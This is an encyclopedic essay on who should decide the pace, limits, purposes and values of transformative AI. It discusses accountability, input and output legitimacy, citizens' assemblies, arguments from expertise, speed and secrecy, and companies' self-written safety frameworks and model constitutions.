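# Democratic legitimacy and public participation in setting priorities for transformative AI

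## The decisions at stake and the channels that make them

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change economies and societies at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, are trying to build it. In doing so, they make choices that many other people will have to live with, such as how fast to proceed and what a model must refuse to do. Governments make some of these choices too, and companies and governments occasionally consult the public. Research on democratic legitimacy in this area concerns who has the right to make these choices on everyone's behalf, and by what procedure.

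### What "transformative" means

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Holden Karnofsky, 2016) loosely defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It also gives a longer definition, which requires any one of three conditions. The first is AI that can do, without human help, all the work of the scientists behind some technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size. The second is AI that can do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs of 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people. The third is technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of the transition.

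Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a system could qualify without consciousness and with large gaps in its abilities, provided it was good enough at, say, reading scientific papers and designing experiments. That makes the category wider than artificial general intelligence, which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more, relying on long conversations with three friends in the field, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

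The category of transformative AI is also vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviewed four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous (it is unclear, for example, what would count as a radical change in wealth or power), and Karnofsky admitted that even his longer definition left much to individual judgement. This vagueness probably matters less for questions about who decides than for forecasts, because holding back a training run has consequences whether or not the resulting model counts as transformative.

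### Five kinds of priority

A priority is a choice that rules out other choices. A company sets one when it postpones a training run, but not when it says it favours both speed and safety. Priorities for transformative AI concern its pace, limits and purposes, the values built into models, and how its benefits and burdens are shared.

Pace is the speed at which developers make their systems more capable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Amodei announced the delay in an essay, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage on the forum LessWrong. He said the delay was meant to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its alignment (how reliably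 it behaves as its makers intend), and that no incident had prompted it. *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* (UA.News), which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, notes that the delay may run longer if the work is unfinished in January.

More public control would not necessarily mean more delays of this sort. In the United States in 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all spoke in favor of slowing down, while the elected president, Donald Trump, rejected the idea for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Who should decide and how fast to go are separate questions, and people who care about only one of them tend to confuse the two.

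Limits are rules on what developers may not build, may not release, or may release only after a check. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-wide standards body that would test the most advanced models before release. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, the body could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

Purposes are what the effort is for, such as curing diseases, fighting wars, selling advertising or building the next AI. The current argument is about the last of these. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories from the leading AI companies, warned that those companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the result. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop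 tools for pacing such work. The request concerned pace, but using AI for AI research was a choice of purpose, which the companies had already made.

Developers also decide which values to train into a model, such as what it should refuse, whose sensibilities it should respect, and when it should take sides. In 2023, for its Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic trained a research model on the results and later used one of the principles to train a model it deployed.

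So far, there has been more worry than decision-making about how to share AI's gains and costs. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists job displacement and environmental impact among the recurring concerns in American polls. If machines met Karnofsky's wage condition by doing the work that now earns half of the world's wages, someone would have to decide who receives that money. Failing to decide would also be a choice, because it would favour the machines' owners.

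Real decisions often belong under several of these headings. For example, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. The wait slows development a little and also limits what the company may do with its own product.

### Four channels

A channel is a recognised way of making or shaping such a choice. A company document sets out what a company will do, or what it thinks everyone should do. Legislation is law that a legislature passes. In a public consultation, anyone may comment, but the convener alone decides. In a deliberative process, a group of people, usually picked by lottery, learns about an issue, debates it and makes recommendations. The best-known form is the citizens' assembly.

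| Channel | Who starts it | Who writes the text | Who decides | Does the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company document | The company | Company staff | Executives or the board | At most the company, and often only until it rewrites the text |
| Legislation | Legislators or the government | Legislators and officials, sometimes with lobbyists | The legislature | Everyone the law covers, with courts to enforce it |
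| Public consultation | The body that has a decision to make | The convener drafts, the public comments | The convener | No |
| Deliberative process | A government, company or other sponsor | The participants, usually with staff support | The participants decide what to recommend, the sponsor what to do about it | Only if the sponsor has committed itself in advance |

The table simplifies how these decisions are made. Even in a parliament, the people who write a text may not belong to the body that adopts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* mentions lobbyists who wrote legislation "word for word", citing a bill to roll back the American financial reforms of 2010. The channels also influence one another. In his essay, Amodei both announced a decision about Anthropic and proposed laws for everybody, including mandatory testing by government authorities or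 licensed third parties. The decision took effect because he runs the company, but the proposals have no force until a legislature acts on them.

The power to set the question is easy to overlook. Ovadya and colleagues describe a deliberative process as taking a remit (the question and its boundaries) and a population, and producing a decision made by a representative subset of that population. Whoever writes the remit makes a good part of the decision. An assembly asked "How should this model be released?" cannot easily answer that the model should not be released.

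Ovadya and colleagues also offer a scale, modelled on the autonomy levels for self-driving cars, for how much a democratic process decides rather than just advises. At level 0 an organisation decides alone. At level 1 a democratic process informs the organisation, which interprets the results as it likes. At level 2 the process produces a finished decision that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand. From level 3 the result is binding if it is feasible and within the remit. Level 4 adds an automatic trigger, so the organisation no longer chooses when to ask, and at level 5 the democratic system also controls how and when such processes run. A higher level is not always better on this account, because a binding result commits everyone to a poor decision if the participants were badly informed or unrepresentative.

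The scale helps identify proposals that sound more ambitious than they are. Rose, who used to work on governance at Meta, writes that the public should define the values and priorities while experts handle the technical implementation. That sounds like level 3, but in his example public input helps "inform and scope" legislation, which experts then turn into something feasible, and that is level 1. He does present a move from public input to public oversight as a later step.

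### Accountability, transparency and representation

Any of the four channels can be put to three tests, and each test has a cheap imitation.

People now use "accountability" for almost anything good about an organisation. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, likened the word to a dustbin full of good intentions and proposed a narrower definition, in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Those consequences must be possible, but they need not follow in a given case. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The consequences can be informal. Bovens counts the ruin of a European commissioner's reputation through bad publicity, and he includes ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get things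 put right.

Publishing information is the usual substitute for accountability. A company that posts a long report on its website chooses the timing and form, addresses no one in particular, and cannot be made to answer readers' questions. For Bovens, accountability requires a specific forum and an actor that feels obliged to come forward. He distinguishes it from consultation and participation, which inform a decision beforehand, whereas accountability mostly comes afterward. He does allow for self-imposed obligations, such as voluntary audits. A company could therefore make itself accountable without any law if it gave an outside body the standing to question it and impose negative consequences. It is doubtful that an auditor the company can dismiss for an unfavorable report would qualify.

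Not everyone agrees that consequences are essential. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks that if people pick a representative who already shares their aims, accountability can rest mainly on explanation and discussion, with sanctions playing a minor role. Companies that say they want what the public wants, and ask for trust on that basis, take a similar position. But Mansbridge's model starts with people choosing their representative, and the general public does not choose the directors of an AI company.

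Transparency means that outsiders can see what a decision-maker has done. In *Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making*, de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht (2020) distinguish transparency about a decision, the process behind it, and the reasons for it. They think giving reasons does more to help people accept a decision than disclosing the process. They recall a television sketch in which a clerk types in a claimant's details and announces "Computer says no". Showing the claimant the algorithm would not help much. But acceptance is only one goal of transparency. A court or regulator checking whether a company overruled its own safety testers also needs to see the process.

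Aula and Erkkilä (2024) cite a distinction between the secrecy of organisations that use AI and the opacity of the models themselves. It may be hard for anybody to say why a model gave a certain answer, but it is not hard to say who approved its release and what the testers advised, so difficulty is no excuse for withholding that information.

Representation means that one party speaks or decides for others. The familiar route is election, in which voters give someone the authority to act and can later take it away. Representatives can also resemble the people they represent, which is the argument for sortition, or choosing by lottery. These two routes conflict somewhat, because people chosen by lot don't face re-election. Other representatives simply claim the role. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, argues that all representation consists of such claims, which an audience may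 accept, reject or challenge. A chief executive who says the company is building AI for humanity is making one. Such a claim isn't automatically false, and charities make them daily. But Saward worries that it can also silence the people it invokes, particularly when the claimant can reach the public much more easily than they can.

Companies sometimes treat their users as if they were a constituency. Users have some power because they can leave, and some scholars count market pressure as a form of accountability. It hardly qualifies under Bovens's definition, because a customer who cancels a subscription has not asked a question that the company must answer. She has not authorised anyone to speak for her either. Some people who have never used a model, such as a translator who loses his work to it, have more at stake than most users.

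### A release decision, worked through

If a laboratory trains a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, it has to decide whether to release a model that would help both people who repair software and people who attack it.

In the simplest version, seven executives vote four to three in favour, and the laboratory publishes thirty pages of test results and reasons. Outsiders can see the outcome and the reasons but not the process, because the published pages omit the split vote and the head of testing's request for another month. Nobody outside is entitled to ask about either, so there is no accountability. The executives say they acted in society's interest, which is self-claimed representation.

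If a law required a licence from a safety agency, the agency could demand the test logs, question the executives, refuse the licence and impose fines. These powers would provide full accountability, and the public would be represented indirectly, through elected officials. But transparency to the public might well decrease, because the agency could have good security reasons to keep the logs secret.

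A laboratory might instead invite public comments for thirty days before releasing a model. Even if four thousand people write in, most of them against release, the executives can read every comment and release the model anyway. The commenters are heard, but they have no power over the decision. They also don't represent the public well, because they are only the people who happened to know about the invitation and had time to write.

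Finally, suppose a lottery picks a hundred residents, adjusted so that the group matches the population. They spend five days with experts from both sides and vote seventy to thirty for a three-month delay. The group has a serious claim to represent the residents because it resembles them. If the laboratory promised only to consider the result, the hundred have no more power than the four thousand had. If it promised to comply unless the board vetoed the delay on grounds fixed in advance, the process is at level 2, the level Ovadya and colleagues suggest might suit a release decision. Even then, the hundred are not accountable to anyone for the flaws that went unrepaired during the delay. And if the laboratory can withdraw its promise after the vote, only the fear of embarrassment gives it a reason to comply, unless it has put the commitment into a contract or its charter.

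## Democratic legitimacy and why it is asked of AI companies

The laboratory could have stayed within the law in every version of that release decision. Someone who still thinks that seven executives should not have decided alone must therefore be objecting to something other than illegality. Political theorists would call it a lack of legitimacy. That word has two senses, which people easily confuse.

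### Legal, accepted and rightful

An act is legal if the law permits it. A decision-maker has normative legitimacy if it has the right to decide for others, and perceived legitimacy if those others believe it has that right. Any of these can exist without the others. South Africa's parliament passed the apartheid laws by its own valid procedures, but it had no right to impose them on a majority it had barred from voting. Millions of people can trust a company founder who has no right to decide for them. An honest electoral commission can lose the public's confidence after a disinformation campaign and still have the right to count the votes.

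In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) writes about perceived legitimacy, using social media as his main evidence. The platforms let far more people publish and organise, but the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech, and the firms risked losing users and facing heavier regulation. Abiri thinks that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a similar crisis. He also cites research suggesting that people comply with rules because they regard the authority as proper, not only because the rules benefit them. Anyone who wants a policy to last therefore has reason to care what the public believes.

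Surveys of trust measure perceived legitimacy, which a company can improve with a good advertising campaign. The argument for democratic authorisation concerns normative legitimacy, meaning whether a company has the right to decide, and it would need an answer even if every survey showed complete trust in the laboratories.

### By the people, for the people, and what happens in between

The best-known division of legitimacy comes from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who distinguished input legitimacy (government by the people) from output legitimacy (government for the people) in *Governing in Europe* (1999), a book about the European Union. Decisions have input legitimacy to the extent that they follow from what the people want, and output legitimacy to the extent that they solve problems the people share. Scharpf thought the Union had to rely mostly on output legitimacy, because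 Europeans lacked the common identity that makes a minority willing to be outvoted.

Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process between input and output and depends on whether officials are competent, open, accountable and willing to hear from the people affected. She thought that good results could partly make up for a lack of public say, and vice versa, but that a careful process could not make up for a lack of either. A corrupt or biased process can still discredit a decision that was otherwise popular and effective.

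An AI company can make a fair case for its output legitimacy if its models help cure diseases, and for its throughput legitimacy if it tests them thoroughly and publishes the results. Its case for input legitimacy is much weaker. Abiri notes the same gap at Meta, whose Oversight Board reviews decisions about what people may post and issues reasoned opinions like a court. He argues that such procedures can justify how Meta moderates speech, but not its power to do so.

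In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) asks three questions about power over others: what it is used for, how it is used, and who has the right to use it. These correspond only roughly to output, throughput and input, because the third question is about authorisation, and people can provide input, for instance by answering an opinion poll, without authorising anyone to do anything.

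Australia's Robodebt scandal shows why Lazar separates the question of who authorised a system from the question of how it decides. An automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people it classed as having been overpaid benefits, and its errors fell mostly on those who could least afford them. An elected government ran the scheme, so it was clear who had authorised it. Lazar argues that the fault lay in how the system decided, because it averaged people's incomes under a rule that the government had no right to apply.

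In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal object that "AI governance" often just means whatever mechanisms produce good outcomes and avoid bad ones. They hold that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much of the existing global governance of AI falls short of it.

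### Affected or subjected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to take part in making it. The all-subjected principle limits participation to those who must obey the decision or face a penalty.

Suppose a company in California releases a model that translates contracts, and a translator in Lisbon loses most of her income. The all-affected principle gives her a say in the release because it affected her, but the all-subjected principle does not, because the company has not ordered her to do anything. If Portugal then passes a law requiring translators to certify machine translations, both principles give her a say in that law. If Congress bans the model, the ban saves her income but binds only people under American jurisdiction, so only the all-affected principle gives her a say in it.

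Both principles have awkward results. A new bakery affects the bakery across the road, but hardly anyone thinks the older baker deserves a vote on whether it opens. Yet a rule that counts only commands would exempt a company from the question of democratic legitimacy, however much it changed people's lives, as long as it never told them what to do. Deciding in practice who belongs to the public is a separate and harder problem. Much of the dispute about AI companies depends on which principle people choose, though they don't always realize it.

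### The argument for democratic authorisation

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Choices about the pace and limits of AI exercise power over people who did not agree to it.
2. Power of this kind needs a procedure that gives those people a say.
3. Markets, share ownership and obedience to existing law do not supply one.
4. So these choices need democratic authorisation.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, and critics have attacked each of them.

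### Power without commands

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. AI companies have power by this definition, since the translator in Lisbon cannot shape the prospects of the company's executives the way they have shaped hers.

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that the call to democratise AI rests on weak grounds because it does not answer a demand for legitimation. The all-subjected principle is one way to develop that objection. Under this principle, a state has to justify itself because it gives orders and punishes people who disobey. A company that sells a product does neither, and although its product may change people's prospects, so does any invention.

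One reason to ask AI companies for democratic legitimacy is that they govern, in a fairly strict sense. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution runs. When a company decides which requests its model will refuse, it makes a rule for everyone who uses the model and enforces it automatically. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) adds that many such systems stand between people, as a search engine does between a reader and a writer, and can adjust in real time what passes from one to the other. Whoever runs the system therefore shapes how those people deal with each other.

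This works well for the values that developers build into models. It works less well for pace and limits, because a company gives nobody an order when it starts a training run, so the case there has to rest on risk. If a model could help someone carry out a mass poisoning, releasing it endangers people who have never used it and cannot get away. A man who stores explosives in a block of flats gives his neighbours no orders, but he still needs permission from them or from the law. The comparison supports the premise for dangerous capabilities, but it does little for the translator, whose loss looks more like the older baker's, at least until so many people lose their work at once that they have nowhere else to go.

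Lazar, writing about digital platforms, gives two reasons why users' agreement to the terms of service is not an adequate defense of the companies. First, the data that one person shares allows companies to draw conclusions about others who never agreed. Second, consent counts only if people can reasonably refuse, and he thinks they cannot reasonably opt out of digital life. The second reason is weaker for a chatbot, which many people still do without. But users' consent could not justify a dangerous release anyway, because most of the people it endangers were never shown any terms.

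### Results, rights and votes

Companies that hold power over other people may need to do more than use it well. Lazar rejects the view, which he attributes to the philosopher Richard Arneson, that the right to rule comes from competence alone. He thinks only democratic institutions can realise three values together: freedom from wrongful interference, a society of equals, and a community's control over the terms of its own life. People who live under someone else's unchecked power are at risk of interference even if none comes, and they are not the power holder's equals. He thinks those in power can answer this objection only if they hold office because the people have authorised them, give people a way to challenge them, and keep within limits that the public knows in advance.

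A simpler reply, which does not depend on Lazar's list of values, is that people disagree about what good use of AI would be. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that nearly all companies and governments promise to serve the public interest, but nobody agrees on what it requires. People can appeal to it on either side of disputes about what a model may say, what work it should do and what part it may play in political persuasion. A company that asks people to judge it by its results has usually also chosen the standard for judging those results.

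Other critics fear majorities more than companies. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Masley criticises what he calls homogenizing democracy. He says its supporters hope to discover the good values that most people secretly share and then arrange society around them, with minorities pushed into going along. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* responds to an OpenAI report that used the word "democratic" thirteen times. The group, which campaigns for smaller government, points out that the people acting for a democratic government represent shifting coalitions with interests of their own and can compel obedience by force.

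This seems right about the values built into models. A company has no police to enforce its values, so a religious dissenter who dislikes its chatbot can use another company's. If a majority fixed the values of all chatbots by law, she would have no alternative. Part of the answer is that democracies can limit themselves. Cohen and Suzor mention entrenched rights as a check on majorities, along with courts and ombudsmen that let citizens contest decisions made against them. A legislature can also decide to leave a matter to individual choice. That answer concedes a good deal to the critics, since it means that on some questions the proper democratic decision is to let people and companies choose for themselves.

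The objection is much weaker against giving the public a say over the pace of AI development and dangerous capabilities. If one laboratory releases a model that helps people make poisons, those who disagree with the release cannot opt out of the risk, so the decision binds everyone, whoever makes it.

### Procedures that already exist

Markets and share ownership are poor substitutes for a vote because customers have influence in proportion to what they spend and shareholders in proportion to what they own, so people with the least money have the least say. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) add that no board of directors can adequately represent the societies that artificial general intelligence would transform. They also doubt that unusual corporate structures help much, because investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars will eventually set the agenda. They cite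 OpenAI, where the non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he returned within days.

The law is a more serious candidate. Himmelreich also objects that democratising AI would duplicate existing governance structures, and *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* places him among those who would leave the task to existing political institutions. This reasoning can be extended. Citizens elect a legislature, which could ban or license AI development but has instead kept the general rule that a business may do whatever the law does not forbid. A company that stays within the law therefore acts with permission that the people gave through their representatives. If that permission isn't enough, it is hard to see how anyone could start a new kind of business without a special vote.

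Lazar compares authorisation with consent. Consent is doubtful if the person does not know what she is agreeing to. Others must also be able to tell that she gave it, and she must be able to withdraw it. He imagines a town where a computer system secretly appoints a hundred litter constables and keeps no record. A passer-by whom one of them orders to pick something up can't tell whether the constable is genuine, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables authority. On this view, legislators who have never examined a capability have not knowingly permitted it.

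Obeying the law can also give a company powers that nobody meant it to have. Governments shield platforms from liability for pirated material if the platforms remove it promptly. Platforms minimise their costs by removing too much. Lazar says they are in effect rewriting copyright law without authorisation, while complying with it.

How far this answers the objection depends on what the legislature has done. Its silence is poor evidence of permission when a technology is new, but becomes better evidence as legislators hold hearings, debate bills and turn them down. A parliament that considers a licensing law and rejects it has made a decision, perhaps a bad one, and a critic can hardly say that the people's representatives were never asked. The critic can still say that money distorted the vote, or that some steps are too hard to reverse for silence to be enough. Lazar and Pascal make the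 second argument. They want what they call a democratic greenlight as well as guardrails. In their view, the public should decide whether to build artificial general intelligence at all before it decides how to make it safe. They cite human cloning as proof that societies can choose to slow or stop a technology.

### What would count as authorisation

The conclusion of the four-step argument is less specific than it sounds. Himmelreich opposes one reading of it, that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI. He argues that participation on that scale would consume resources and so lead to injustices, that it would be morally short-sighted and create problems of its own, and that it is the wrong response to the injustices that worry its supporters. He still wants to democratise AI, but by making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. Even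 without citizens voting on AI models, a licensing agency with a clear statute, public reasons for its decisions and a right of appeal might meet both his requirements and those of the four-step argument.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments, similar to his doubts about participation, that they consider initially plausible but mistaken. They also observe that people still disagree about what democratising AI means, which probably explains some of the dispute.

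A company cannot supply democratic authorisation itself, however sincerely it tries. Lazar and Pascal welcome the laboratories' experiments with public input, but they distinguish input from control, because whoever accepts the input has already decided where to allow it. Similarly, Erman and Furendal accept in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* (2024) that technology companies may strengthen accountability and transparency, but argue that they lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic.

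### The argument from expertise

Many people who accept all of this in principle still think AI is a bad place to apply it. Their best reason is that the decisions are technical. For example, whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen is a question of fact, and few voters or legislators could assess the evidence. A mistake could kill a great many people. If one group is much more likely to get the answer right, it seems reckless to let anyone else decide. Philosophers call rule by the most knowledgeable "epistocracy."

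In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and answers the expert with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but he is still free to refuse her advice.

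Estlund needs more than the retort, because in politics someone has to decide. He also claims that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view among them, and that reasonable people can always dispute who the wise are. Those who pass a test of knowledge may share a bias that the test doesn't detect. But he thinks competence matters too. On his account, a democratic procedure has authority partly because it tends to do better than a random choice would, so fairness alone could not give authority to a system that reliably produced disasters.

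His argument is strongest where nobody can check the expertise. An evaluator who says a model can find flaws in software can demonstrate it. No test will show whether a two-year delay is worth the deaths from diseases the model might have helped to cure, and the people who run the laboratories have no special knowledge on that question. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that the goal of artificial general intelligence itself involves choices about values and so requires politically legitimate procedures.

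Rose proposes a compromise in which the public sets goals and experts find the means. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a campaign statement, likewise proposes that citizens' assemblies decide which risks are unacceptable and technical bodies turn those decisions into standards. These roles overlap, because citizens cannot sensibly choose an acceptable level of risk without knowing the trade-offs at each level, and those estimates come from experts, many of whom the companies employ. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes a more flexible mixture, in which the public says which reasons matter and experts may add reasons that people have missed or veto some of the public's. The veto would need limits to prevent experts from taking back control.

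Most patients would choose a drug that works better over one that doctors can explain better, so medicine seems to be a counterexample to the demand for explanations. Lazar replies that medicine has features that other uses of power often lack. Doctors can test how well a treatment works in randomised trials, patients have good reason to trust doctors, and their interests largely coincide. An AI company can run trials on some of its claims, but not on whether society should automate AI research this year, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

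### Speed

One objection to requiring public approval for AI development is that it takes too long. A laboratory that waits for approval may lose its lead, and with it any influence over what happens next, to a rival that cares less about democratic authorisation, possibly in a country with no elections. Democratic procedures also take months or years, and models change faster than that, so a public decision might concern a system that nobody uses any more.

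One Project answers that a citizens' assembly can produce policy in weeks, faster than most legislatures, and that rules binding every company would remove the fear of falling behind competitors. One Project campaigns for such assemblies, and its estimate leaves out the time a government would need to turn recommendations into enforceable rules. Its argument for common rules is stronger. It holds within one country and among countries that cooperate, but common rules alone would not restrain a rival outside the agreement. One Project responds that a few democratic states control the supply of advanced chips.

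A more modest reply is that authorisation can come before action. Legislatures routinely give health officials power to quarantine people in an outbreak. The officials act within hours and have to explain themselves afterwards. A law could similarly allow a company or an agency to release, delay or withdraw models quickly within stated limits. Urgency is therefore a good argument for delegating power, but someone still has to delegate it beforehand. The limits would be difficult to write, since lawmakers would have to describe capabilities that do not yet exist.

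The companies also have more freedom to delay than the argument implies. Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining suggests that a leading developer can make time when it thinks the reason is good enough.

### Secrecy

Some of the facts behind a release decision are dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model helped testers design a weapon would help anyone who wanted to make one, and details of a laboratory's defences would help thieves steal the model's weights. But people cannot authorise what they are not allowed to know about. If the facts must stay secret, the argument goes, the decision has to stay with those who already know them.

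Lazar argues that publicity is part of what it means to have authority. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those in power are acting within the rules and with authorisation. Those in power owe the political community an explanation, but the community can receive it through its representatives, so not everyone has to see everything. Lazar gives the example of an army, which shouldn't explain its AI-assisted decisions to the enemy but should explain them, in a secure setting, to the elected representatives who oversee it.

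Showing the material to representatives in confidence avoids the danger of publication, but voters must then rely on representatives who can't tell them what they saw. That is a real drawback, although voters already do this with the intelligence services. The representatives also need staff who can understand the material. The argument for confidential disclosure is stronger when the secrecy is commercial. OpenAI declined to say what data it had used to train GPT-4, or how many parameters (roughly, weights) the model had. A company may have sound business reasons for withholding such information from competitors, but those reasons don't apply to a regulator.

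### A laboratory that always chooses well

Legitimacy depends on more than good outcomes. A laboratory could make no mistakes, releasing each model at the best possible moment, refusing only what it should, and sharing the gains generously, and still not be fully legitimate.

Lazar would still object. He thinks people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator, just because he is a dictator. He also describes a man who bases every decision on his horoscope and does well by luck. The man's life goes as it would have if he had understood his choices, but he is less in charge of it. A public that prospers under an AI laboratory it cannot question is likewise less in charge of what happens to it.

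The dictator comparison is somewhat unfair to the laboratory, which can't imprison anyone. A better complaint is that the example leaves out the position of outsiders, who can't know that the laboratory always chooses well. They can know only that it has done so until now, and they couldn't remove the people responsible if it changed. Choosing well can also mean trading some people's interests against others'. Suppose the laboratory prevents a catastrophe by holding back a model for two years, but some patients die of a disease that the model would have helped to treat. The delay may have been right. The patients' families can accept that and still object that the people who decided had no mandate and didn't have to hear the families' side first.

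None of this proves that stopping the laboratory would be right. Lazar accepts that a good enough end could justify power that lacks legitimacy if less objectionable means would not achieve something comparable, though he thinks using that power would still be morally objectionable in some respect. If the choice were between an unauthorised laboratory and a catastrophe, most people would choose the laboratory. The laboratory would then be justified in using power it had no right to, which would be a reason to establish proper authority as soon as possible.

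Lazar and Pascal also warn that if AI became better than people at making and enforcing rules, institutions would be tempted to hand over those tasks, and then the setting of priorities as well. Each step might improve the results, but they think democracy could end this way even if no AI system escaped control.

### A drug company and a car maker

If AI companies need democratic authorisation because their decisions affect everyone, other companies seem to need it too. Car makers changed the shape of cities, and their products kill pedestrians who never bought a car. A drug company that drops research on a disease may determine what happens to everyone who has it. Yet hardly anyone demands a public vote on next year's cars, which suggests that affecting everyone is not enough to make democratic authorisation necessary.

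One Project's statement holds that no small group, "not even the best-intentioned CEOs", deserves to direct a technology as consequential as AI, and it applies the same reasoning to drug, fossil fuel and social media companies. Extending the argument this far will make it more attractive to readers who want that much economic democracy, but will give others a reason to look for a faulty premise.

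But drug companies and car makers are less free than this comparison implies. In the United States, a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration has found it safe and effective. Car makers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and governments decide where the roads go. Elected legislatures authorised these limits, and officials who answer to those legislatures enforce them. American law requires no comparable approval before a company trains or releases a general-purpose AI model, so treating AI companies like drug companies or car makers would mean placing more limits on them.

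No public body tells a drug company which diseases to study, although public funding and patents influence the choice. A critic who accepts that freedom needs a reason to deny it to an AI developer, and the best available reason is the scale of the risk. A drug company can withdraw a bad drug, and the patients in its trials have agreed to take part. If the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* are right about how close AI companies are to automating AI research, those companies have chosen a purpose that puts everyone at risk and could do harm that may be impossible to undo. If the signatories are exaggerating, the case for treating AI developers differently is much weaker, and good consumer and safety law might be enough.

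## Documents in which companies bind themselves

Since American AI companies need no licence to train or release a model, the most detailed rules they face are often ones they wrote themselves. Safety frameworks, which mostly concern the pace and limits of development, set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or a halt. Model constitutions set out the values and behaviour that companies train their models to adopt.

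A promise of this kind doesn't obviously bind anyone, but two mechanisms can make it harder to break. One is recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. The other is legislation, because lawmakers may copy a promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, credits such frameworks with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Neither mechanism gives an outsider the right to insist that a company keep its promise.

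### Who writes them and who may change them

Under Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, propose any changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so it does not have to give the public advance notice.

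Anthropic has used this procedure often, issuing nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It posts marked-up copies of its recent smaller revisions but lists the big rewrite of February 2026 without one. That rewrite replaced so much that a comparison might not have helped.

Employees who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously and can bypass the officer in charge. The company promises to investigate, correct any problems, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. If a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board and "may" tell the public. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were good. The policy sets no fines and gives outsiders no right to sue.

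Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to the company's internal councils. Company staff wrote each framework, and the company can rewrite it.

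Constitutions are even less formal. Anthropic published a new one for its Claude models in January 2026. Amanda Askell, a philosopher on its staff, was the main author, and the company sought comments from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec, which has served the same purpose for OpenAI's models since 2024. Both companies expect to keep revising these texts and can do so without anyone else's agreement.

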